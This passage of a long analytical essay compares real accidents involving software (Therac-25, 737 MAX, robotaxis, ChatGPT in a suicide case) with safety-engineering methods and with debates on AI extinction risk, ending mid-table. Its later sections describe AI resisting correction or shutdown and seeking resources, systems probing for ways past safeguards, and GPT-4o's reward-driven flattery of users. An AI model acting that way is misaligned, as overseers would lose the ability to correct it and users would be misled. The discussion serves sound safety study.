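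Airbags once posed a similar problem. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. By one estimate, they had also killed about 320 people by the start of 2009, many of them children or small adults sitting close to the bag. Carmakers kept the airbags but made them inflate less forcefully.

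## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents almost second by second. In others, it is still in dispute whether the software contributed at all.

| Case | What failed | Last barrier | Who investigated | How well the cause is established | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software let the strong beam fire with the turntable in the wrong position | An operator, who saw only an obscure error code | Hospital physicists and the FDA, then Leveson and Turner | Well: a physicist reproduced one of the two errors at will | Hardware protection independent of the software |
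| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of one false sensor reading | The pilots | Accident investigators in three countries, and Congress | Very well | MCAS compares two sensors and no longer pushes repeatedly |
| Uber, Tempe | Software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed | An operator watching television | The NTSB | Very well | Uber left the car's factory braking on |
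| Cruise, San Francisco | The car misjudged where it had hit a woman and pulled over with her underneath | Nobody in the car; remote staff connected too late | Firms that Cruise hired, and regulators | Well, though largely from reports Cruise paid for | The car stays put after such a crash |
| Tesla, Key Largo | The driver looked away, and Autopilot did not stop the car | The driver | Police, and both sides' experts in court | The events well; Autopilot's share is under appeal | Stronger warnings in a later recall |
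| Waymo, school buses | An update made cars drive past stopped buses | Usually nobody; once, a remote agent | Waymo, NHTSA and the NTSB | Well for the original fault, on Waymo's account; later passes are unexplained | New software, which NHTSA is reviewing |
| TruDi | Allegedly, the screen showed instruments in the wrong place | The surgeon | Reuters and plaintiffs' lawyers | Not established | Recalls, but none tied to the strokes |
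| ChatGPT, Adam Raine | Allegedly, safeguards gave way over months of conversation | Nobody else saw the conversations | Lawyers and reporters | Not established | Parental controls and age estimates |

### Patterns and exceptions

A person was the last safeguard in most of these cases, but they failed for different reasons. The Therac-25 operator knew almost nothing about the danger, and surgeons using TruDi allegedly had false information. The MAX pilots faced several alarms at once and had little time to interpret them. Uber's operator and George McGee were not looking at the road. Waymo's remote agent in Austin answered the car's query incorrectly. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A louder alarm might have made McGee look up, but the MAX pilots already had too many alarms. "Human oversight" therefore means little until a designer says which of these problems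 it is supposed to solve.

The Cruise and ChatGPT cases fit this pattern badly, because the Cruise car moved again before anyone could intervene and only Adam Raine could see his conversations. The table also makes people look worse at preventing harm than they are, because most of these cases became known only after every barrier had failed. The Lion Air crew who switched off the electric trim on an earlier flight may well have prevented a crash, and Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route many times without killing anyone.

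Several makers changed a system without properly reconsidering what could go wrong. AECL removed hardware interlocks, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, and Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Waymo's update also created a new danger, but outsiders don't know what analysis the company did beforehand, and even a careful analysis can miss something. Cruise is the clearest exception. The published accounts of its crash include no recent change, and its engineers had never analysed the situation that arose, so a rule to repeat the hazard analysis after every change would not have helped.

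Companies discounted early warnings in most of the well-documented cases. AECL told clinics that an overdose was impossible. Uber knew that some operators used their phones, Tesla's systems recorded McGee's repeated strikeouts, and OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. It is hard to judge the companies fairly, because such signals look obvious after an accident but beforehand are mixed with many others that lead to nothing. The strikeouts and flagged messages are stronger evidence than most, since the companies had defined them as signs of trouble. Waymo is a partial exception because it found a cause within about two months of the faulty release and updated every car, though it refused Austin's request to stay off the roads at school times.

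*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares real cases with three categories of AI accident from a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One is "safe exploration", which means keeping a system from doing harm while it learns. The Tempe crash seems to belong there, since Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads. It also resembles what researchers call absent supervision, because the operator was in no position to step in. But a category that describes only the algorithm leaves out the fact that Uber had cameras for checking on its operators and managers rarely looked at the footage.

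Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in everyday engineering, test their theories against real accidents, and consult the people a system could hurt as well as its designers. The Therac-25's one-byte counter and Waymo's rule about blocking buses support studying everyday engineering. But the paper has weaknesses. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash and traced several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture, which the paper wrongly calls the official cause. Raji and Dobbe also picked their cases to match their categories, and they say one of them, IBM's Watson cancer adviser, closed before doctors trusted it with real patients. The paper is good evidence that the vocabulary has gaps, but it doesn't show how often those gaps matter.

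### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

The heading "What failed" fits several of these cases poorly, because the parts did what their designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example. A car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. On the state's car ferries, the rental cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

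System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions before they cause a loss. It has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard has to describe the whole system, so "brake failure" doesn't qualify, but "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" does. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint: the aircraft must keep its distance.
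2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands go down and what feedback comes back. Every controller, human or computer, acts on some picture of the process, which may be wrong.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. An aircraft's automatic brakes could fail to engage on landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed down.
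4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They ask why a controller might take each unsafe action, and also how a safe command might be given without being followed.

Analysts must keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail when needed. For example, an unsafe action by the automatic brakes stays on the list even if the pilots can brake by hand. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, by contrast, relied on pilots responding promptly.

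### A chatbot and a person in crisis

The same steps apply to a chatbot talking with someone who may be suicidal. The loss is the person's death or injury. A hazard in the handbook's sense must be something the designers can control, which here is what the chatbot does. The hazard is therefore a conversation that adds to the danger or keeps it hidden from anyone who could help. The user being suicidal doesn't count as a hazard, because theechatbot's designers can't control it, just as the engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind.

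At the top of the control structure, company managers decide how to train the language model and which safeguards to use. Below them are the model, which writes the replies, and moderation software, which scores messages for risk. The user's messages and the scores are the feedback. If the Raines' complaint is right, a diagram of ChatGPT's control structure would have shown an obvious gap, because no alert based on the scores reached a person. Chatbots also usually get no feedback on what a user does after closing the app.

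The third step then gives four kinds of unsafe action:

| Kind of action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The user describes a plan to die, and the reply contains no referral to help | A disclosed plan must trigger a referral |
| Provided when dangerous | The user calls suicide a reasonable choice, and the reply affirms this | Replies must not endorse suicide, however the user frames it |
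| Provided too late | A referral arrives only after several messages about methods | The referral must come before anything else |
| Stopped too soon | Stricter safeguards switch on, then lapse when the user changes the subject or opens a new chat | Safeguards must stay on until there is good evidence that the danger has passed |

The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time. A referral is a single message, but a stricter mode can last for days, and somebody has to decide when it ends.

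Tests on current kinds of chatbot suggest these dangers are realistic. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports 157,054 turns of simulated conversation with four language models, based on published cases, and 51,693 harmful responses. The models often missed indirect signs of distress or treated worrying behaviour as normal. Some refused to engage at all, which can also be unsafe. The simulations focused on people in trouble, so the figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports a test of five models on more than 2,000 user messages, and attributes good responses more to safety engineering than to model size. A test that uses separate messages is useful for the first two rows of the table but can't reveal a safeguard that fails an hour into a conversation.

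Designers also need to know which signals should trigger a referral. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a study by practising therapists and AI researchers, compared chatbots' replies with clinical guidelines using seven established risk factors. Those factors are a better starting point than a list of alarming words.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, so the problem in his case may not have been a missing referral. The fourth step covers this possibility, because in it the analyst examines what happens when a safe action has no effect. The analyst would want to know what the system does after three referrals have failed, and simply making another would not be enough.

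### Approval, reporting and investigation

Aircraft, cars and medical devices are regulated differently. In the United States, an airliner can't enter service until the FAA has approved its design, although the maker's own employees do much of the checking under delegated authority. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can order every operator to correct it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, whereas European countries approve new types of car before sale. No US federal standard includes a test of how well software drives, and NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls. Medical devices fall between the two, since most moderate-risk products go through 510(k) clearance and injuries are reported once the products are in use. General-purpose chatbots need no comparable approval.

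Aviation also collects warnings from people who might otherwise keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

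A confidential reporting system like this would suit driverless cars and chatbots, because a fault that causes a near miss at one company could easily cause an accident at another. Employees can blow the whistle, but that means accusing their employer, and few people will do so over something that hurt nobody. Confidential reports are useful for discovering dangers, but they can't be used to calculate accident rates because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

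Independent investigators matter because they choose their own questions. The NTSB does not regulate aircraft, so it could criticise the FAA's assumptions about pilots without criticising itself. Koopman points out that the reports Cruise commissioned explicitly excluded the company's safety engineering practices, so he had to work out the engineering lessons from documents written mainly for other purposes. The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes, and no equivalent American body examines injuries from devices or chatbots. Since 2023, England has had an independent body that investigates health care, and the law protects what staff tell its investigators. It could in principle examine an injury involving software like TruDi.

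### What the car standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, stresses that the standard treats software failures as systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove. The standard therefore concentrates on how engineers develop the code, as aviation's software guidance does.

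To set the level of rigour, engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation from 1 to 4, and difficulty of control from 1 to 3. The standard uses a table, but adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and 7 means level A, the least strict. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that disables a driverless car's brakes in city traffic might score

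3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

A fault that makes the car move off with someone underneath could be just as deadly and just as hard to control, but the situation is very rare:

3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

So the rating drops from the strictest level to the least strict. This makes sense for one car, which will probably never run anyone over, but less sense for a company with thousands of cars running the same software, because the situation will eventually arise somewhere in the fleet.

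ISO 21448 is the standard that fits the Cruise crash. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says the idea behind it is that engineers must provide evidence that a system is safe when operating as intended. They look for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and for foreseeable misuse by drivers. They then redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known dangers, and search for unknown ones. Waymo's school-bus problem became a known danger when a television station broadcast it, but engineers following the standard are meant to find such dangers earlier.

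UL 4600 requires a safety case, and Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, included long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the maker must either address or give a reason for not addressing. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal a mistaken assumption. It doesn't specify how safe the product must be, and American law doesn't require companies to follow it.

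### Safety cases and paper safety

British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil followed in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. Where safety cases are required, the operator must argue that its installation is safe, and the regulator can challenge the argument.

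In a simple safety case for a robotaxi, the main claim might be that the car never moves with a person beneath it. The argument is that after any impact the car waits until a remote operator confirms that the area is clear. The evidence might include tests with dummies in many positions and records of how accurately operators judge what they see. This gives critics a specific claim to challenge. For example, they could point out that Waymo's agent misjudged a school bus in Austin and ask how often an operator would miss a person under a car.

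A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes, which engineers call paper safety. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the hazard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

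Feakins and colleagues see a similar risk in the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. Most of these are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have revealed no dangerous behaviour. Besides testing an aeroplane, aircraft engineers record the design decisions that make a crash unlikely, and they keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft is retired. In one proposed AI safety case, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why passing those tests would establish this. The criticism is sound, but nobody yet knows which design decisions make a language model reliably safe, so developers have less to put in a safety case than aircraft makers do.

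### Do these practices prevent accidents?

Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death fell roughly 39-fold, from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But engines, radar, simulators and collision warnings also improved over those decades, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from certification, reporting or investigation. Approval before use can still fail. Leveson and Thomas describe lithium-ion batteries that the manufacturer estimated would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. One malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft.

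Workplace inspections provide better evidence. California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare inspected firms with similar uninspected ones. In a 2012 paper, they reported 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected firms. Random selection makes this result much more convincing than a falling accident rate, though it concerns factories and other workplaces rather than software.

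The mixed results of surgical checklists, which medicine borrowed partly from aviation, are a reason for caution about transferring methods from one field to another. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist. But David Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths when hospitals across Ontario introduced checklists under a government policy. The Ontario hospitals started with a lower death rate, which made improvement harder. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without changing what they did.

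The evidence for STPA and safety cases is weaker. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and they offer no data on accidents. Finding more possible causes is useful only if engineers act on them. Leveson argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe, and that few researchers had tested whether the approach works. A trial of either method would be hard to run because the accidents they should prevent are rare.

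### Can anyone certify a system with no fixed use?

Safety engineers assess a product for a particular use. The main claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) holds only while a system is "operating within its defined scope". Car engineers call this scope the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather they designed the system for. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits. Machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) liked the structure that hazard analysis provides but worried about applying it before they knew where a system would be used.

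In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that safety depends on the people, procedures and equipment around a model, so a safety claim about the model alone is meaningless. Like Leveson, he distinguishes safety from reliability. Pilots can cope with an unreliable weather forecast, for example, but an accurate face-recognition system can be dangerous if someone wants to use it to persecute people. For many safety-critical jobs, he recommends simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

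Khlaaf agrees that assessing a general model for every possible task is intractable, but thinks it is unnecessary. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of an AI model, just as aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. A hospital could assess a model for summarising patients' notes without checking whether it also gives good legal advice.

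This works when an organisation controls the use, but less well for ChatGPT, whose users decide what to ask. Adam Raine and Mathias Habib both used it for schoolwork at first. A company can't exclude crisis conversations as unintended, but it can treat them as a foreseeable use and analyse them separately. OpenAI already recognises such conversations well enough to estimate how many people have them each week. Protecting each person is harder than estimating the total. If the software misses 200,000 people in crisis and wrongly flags 200,000 others, the total is still correct, but the people it missed get no protection.

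Narrower products are easier to control. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an imaginary assistant that reschedules meetings and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting, and the assistant reveals the reason when it tells colleagues the new time. The researchers adapted STPA to turn this danger into a precise rule: no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. Separate software checks each action against the rule before the assistant can carry it out, so safety doesn't depend on the language model following instructions. A search of a mathematical model of the system found leaks only when the rule was absent. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and the researchers had not yet built the checking software for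 real products.

Such a barrier resembles the hardware interlock that the Therac-25 lacked. It works because a calendar can label an appointment as private. Nobody can label as reliably which replies will make a desperate person feel worse, so a chatbot's safeguards have to rely partly on the judgment of another model, which can also make mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and identifies dangers such as the tool emailing a report while errors remain unresolved.

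Companies had made limited use of these methods by 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading AI developers had published safety frameworks but described no structured hazard analysis in detail. Developers could begin with a few uses in which mistakes can kill, such as conversations about suicide or about stopping a prescription drug, and repeat the analysis before every major update. An aircraft maker needs approval for a major change to a certified design, but OpenAI could release its flattering GPT-4o update without testing for excessive agreement.

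## Why these injuries are treated apart from extinction risk

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, about one in every 22 million people alive at the time. People who worry that AI could end humanity usually treat such losses as a separate subject. They argue that extinction would be incomparably worse, that nobody could learn from it, that few institutions work to prevent it, and that it would happen in a different way.

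Existential risk is slightly broader than extinction risk. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a threat that intelligent life that originated on Earth will go extinct prematurely or suffer a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The philosopher Toby Ord refers to humanity instead of intelligent life. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows Ord and includes any decline in prospects from which humanity could never recover.

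An existential catastrophe is defined more by its permanence than by the number of deaths. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would, even if it killed very few. But in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show that both sides of the public debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they suggest that the debate is mainly about extinction.

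### Vast stakes and tiny probabilities

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Better driver monitoring will certainly prevent 500 deaths. Research on advanced AI will lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves on average

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives,

or 16 times as many. Future generations make the comparison far more lopsided. Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, in which case the same research is worth 10 billion lives.

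With numbers like these, the stakes outweigh everything else, however small the probability. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile, however little Pascal believes him. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say which step in the arithmetic is wrong.

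There is also a more practical objection. Nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the probability of extinction, or even be sure of its direction, since research meant to make AI safer might also speed up its development. If the programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls to

(0.51 − 0.49) × 8,000 = 160 lives,

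and driver monitoring becomes the better choice.

Many researchers, however, don't think the risk itself is tiny. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Individual estimates range from practically zero to 99%, so no single estimate deserves much trust. But a 10% risk is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and regulators ground airliners over far smaller risks. Pascal's mugging is a better objection to precise claims about how much a particular research project would help.

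### Learning from accidents

Boeing changed MCAS after two crashes, and Cruise changed its software after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make such changes. Ord therefore treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

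Extinction risk is also much harder to estimate from past data than the risk of injury. Every mile Waymo's cars drive without a death lowers the upper limit that Waymo can put on their death rate. Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence of safety, because no one could be around to observe a record in which humanity had died out, and most of the record predates AI.

The contrast between extinction and ordinary accidents is real but easy to exaggerate. Both the 737 MAX and the Therac-25 had further accidents before their makers finished fixing them. Engineers also don't always need an accident to learn from, since they calculate an airliner's risk of catastrophic failure before it enters service.

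Some critics also doubt that humanity would get only one chance. They argue that before a superintelligence could threaten everyone, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy and perhaps give it weapons. People could stop at any of these points or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later opportunities would help much, because a superintelligence would by definition be better at planning and persuasion than the people trying to stop it. This reply is convincing if such a system appears suddenly, but if AI improves gradually, weaker systems will probably make smaller mistakes first, and people could learn from those.

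### Who already works on the problem

An extra researcher usually achieves more on a problem that few others are studying. A carmaker whose product injures someone may have to answer to NHTSA, a jury and an insurer, but no comparable institutions exist for extinction risk. Liability is especially ill suited to preventing extinction, because nobody would survive to sue and because a company worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, however much damage it causes.

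The claim that product safety is already well covered applies much more to aircraft than to chatbots, which need no approval and have no board to investigate accidents. Someone who wants to work on a neglected problem could reasonably choose chatbot injuries.

Extinction risk has also become less neglected. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. Political attention doesn't necessarily lead to research or enforceable rules, so the argument from neglect may still hold. It needs current figures on funding and staff to support it.

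### A faulty part or a wrong aim

Most arguments about extinction involve a very capable system pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly. The Therac-25 had no goals, so its software could not look for a way around a hardware interlock.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, so the system's goal will probably differ from theirs. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources, and cannot achieve it once switched off. A capable system would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist correction. This prediction is called instrumental convergence. If the system had also improved itself far beyond human ability, people could not regain control. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain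 useful material.

If this is right, ordinary barriers offer much less protection. Two independent interlocks rarely fail together by chance, but a system looking for a way past them could keep trying until it found conditions that defeat both.

Experts disagree about whether future AI will behave this way. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters, one that tended to see AI as a controllable tool and one that tended to see it as an agent that people might fail to control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation. Most (63%) had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field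 also belonged to, so these percentages may not represent the profession. Still, the clusters suggest that people often disagree about extinction because they imagine different kinds of machine.

The two mechanisms overlap. GPT-4o began flattering users after OpenAI gave too much weight to their approval, which is a small example of a system pursuing the wrong aim. Conversely, a terrorist who used AI to design a deadly pathogen could cause a global catastrophe even if the software had no aims. Both groups cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents reached real outside systems during tests.

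Another argument is that ordinary care would deal with both kinds of danger. On this view, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so reducing those failings, which is worth doing anyway, would make special work on extinction risk largely unnecessary. Uber's neglected camera footage and AECL's denials show how much ordinary failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues reply that separate teams might each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination. If that also counts as a human failing, they say, then so does the cause of every technological accident, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

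### How one subject became two

When AI safety began its recent growth as a field, it was about more than extinction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated accidents as a single subject, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Their main example was an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going around it, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it up because its reward depended on seeing no mess. While experimenting, it might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss such problems without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios often made the discussion too speculative. They also expected these problems to become more important as AI took on more important work.

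Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It cited the cleaning-robot paper as a landmark in that field.

Meanwhile, researchers concerned with bias, privacy and accountability had founded their own conferences. The two largest, AIES and FAccT, both date from 2018. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two communities to different traditions. Safety researchers drew on Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Ethics researchers drew on critical theory and the social study of technology. By 2023 prominent people were publicly separating the two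 sets of concerns. Kasirzadeh reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about AI's dangers, said the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI, were not "existentially serious".

### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then examined who had written papers with whom. Of these papers, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about half.

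Other results make the gap look smaller. The same study classed 51% of those authors as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled at random. Most research networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, so the 58% figure is only weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics.

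Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss. They collected 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 on AI safety, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. The other 163 papers fell into three groups:

| Approach to the other field | Papers |
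|---|---|
| Puts the two fields' concerns side by side without real debate | 72 |
| Examines disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |
| Attacks or dismisses the other field | 32 |

Fewer than 2% of the ethics papers were confrontational, though that was about four times the share among the safety papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

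The 95.4% figure overstates the hostility between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also includes papers that had no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on recognising blurred photographs, for example, can be useful without discussing extinction. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers and at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the improved figure isn't an independent check.

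Both studies compare safety with ethics, which is not quite the same as comparing extinction with injury. Their samples count much work on making ordinary software robust as "safety", and work on biased hiring and copyright as "ethics". An engineer who studies why cars pass school buses might publish in a transport journal and appear in neither sample. The studies are good evidence of separate research communities, but they don't show how separate crash investigators are from people who study superintelligence.

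### The case for a single field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as concerned with future catastrophes. Where the field's boundary is drawn affects whom researchers read and work with, and which experts governments consult. Under their definition, research on privacy or bias would be as much a part of AI safety as research on machines that escape control, and people would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent.

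That is a good argument against excluding someone from a government panel because she studies today's products, but it doesn't help in deciding how to divide a budget. Medicine includes both heart surgery and epidemic control, yet the specialists train and work separately. Specialists in AI safety could do the same under a shared name.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that AI safety continues the older work of making technology safe. It reviews 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The most common type was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction. Only some of the papers in that last group discussed extinction directly. The review warns that presenting AI safety as a campaign against extinction could put off researchers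 who want to make AI safer for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

The review's methods favour this conclusion. It searched for words such as "robust", which bring in many technical papers, and left out the online forums where much of the debate about extinction takes place. It also excluded papers too specific to one application, which probably removed some of the work closest to actual injuries. The review therefore shows that peer-reviewed AI safety research is broad, but not what most people in the field care about.

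These two arguments for unity also conflict. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to place AI safety within the tradition of safety engineering, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it is a mistake to treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

### Small harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh challenges the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be one sudden event. In her accumulative account, AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, that weaken institutions, markets and trust between people. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

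The argument depends on harm outpacing repair, because otherwise harm does not accumulate. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and a major war would remove 60. AI-related harm removes three points a year and repairs restore two, so after 45 years the society has 55 points left and the war destroys it. If repairs restored three points a year, it would still have 100 and would survive.

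Injuries often lead to repairs, as when a crash results in a recall, so a steady number of them need not weaken society. They would matter more if companies concealed them, regulators lost the ability to investigate, or people stopped believing official findings. The accumulative account therefore links extinction more closely to the failure of institutions than to injuries themselves. The account is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the threshold for collapse lies, and societies have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics. But if she is right, people would have many opportunities to intervene, which would undermine the claim that nobody can learn before an existential catastrophe.

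### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics think attention to extinction risk does harm now. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The suspicion is understandable, because a company can look responsible by worrying about a hypothetical system while resisting rules for the product it sells.

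Swoboda and colleagues break the claim into parts. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives too much influence, and lets companies and politicians concentrate on the future. They answer that ChatGPT's success explains the investment better, and that executives would be influential anyway. They also cite California, where the governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. This is useful evidence against the idea that politicians ignore present harms, but one governor's decisions don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

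The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

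In the third and largest experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious. Headlines about existential risk made people in the first and third experiments more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their effect on views of immediate harms was mixed:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
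| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
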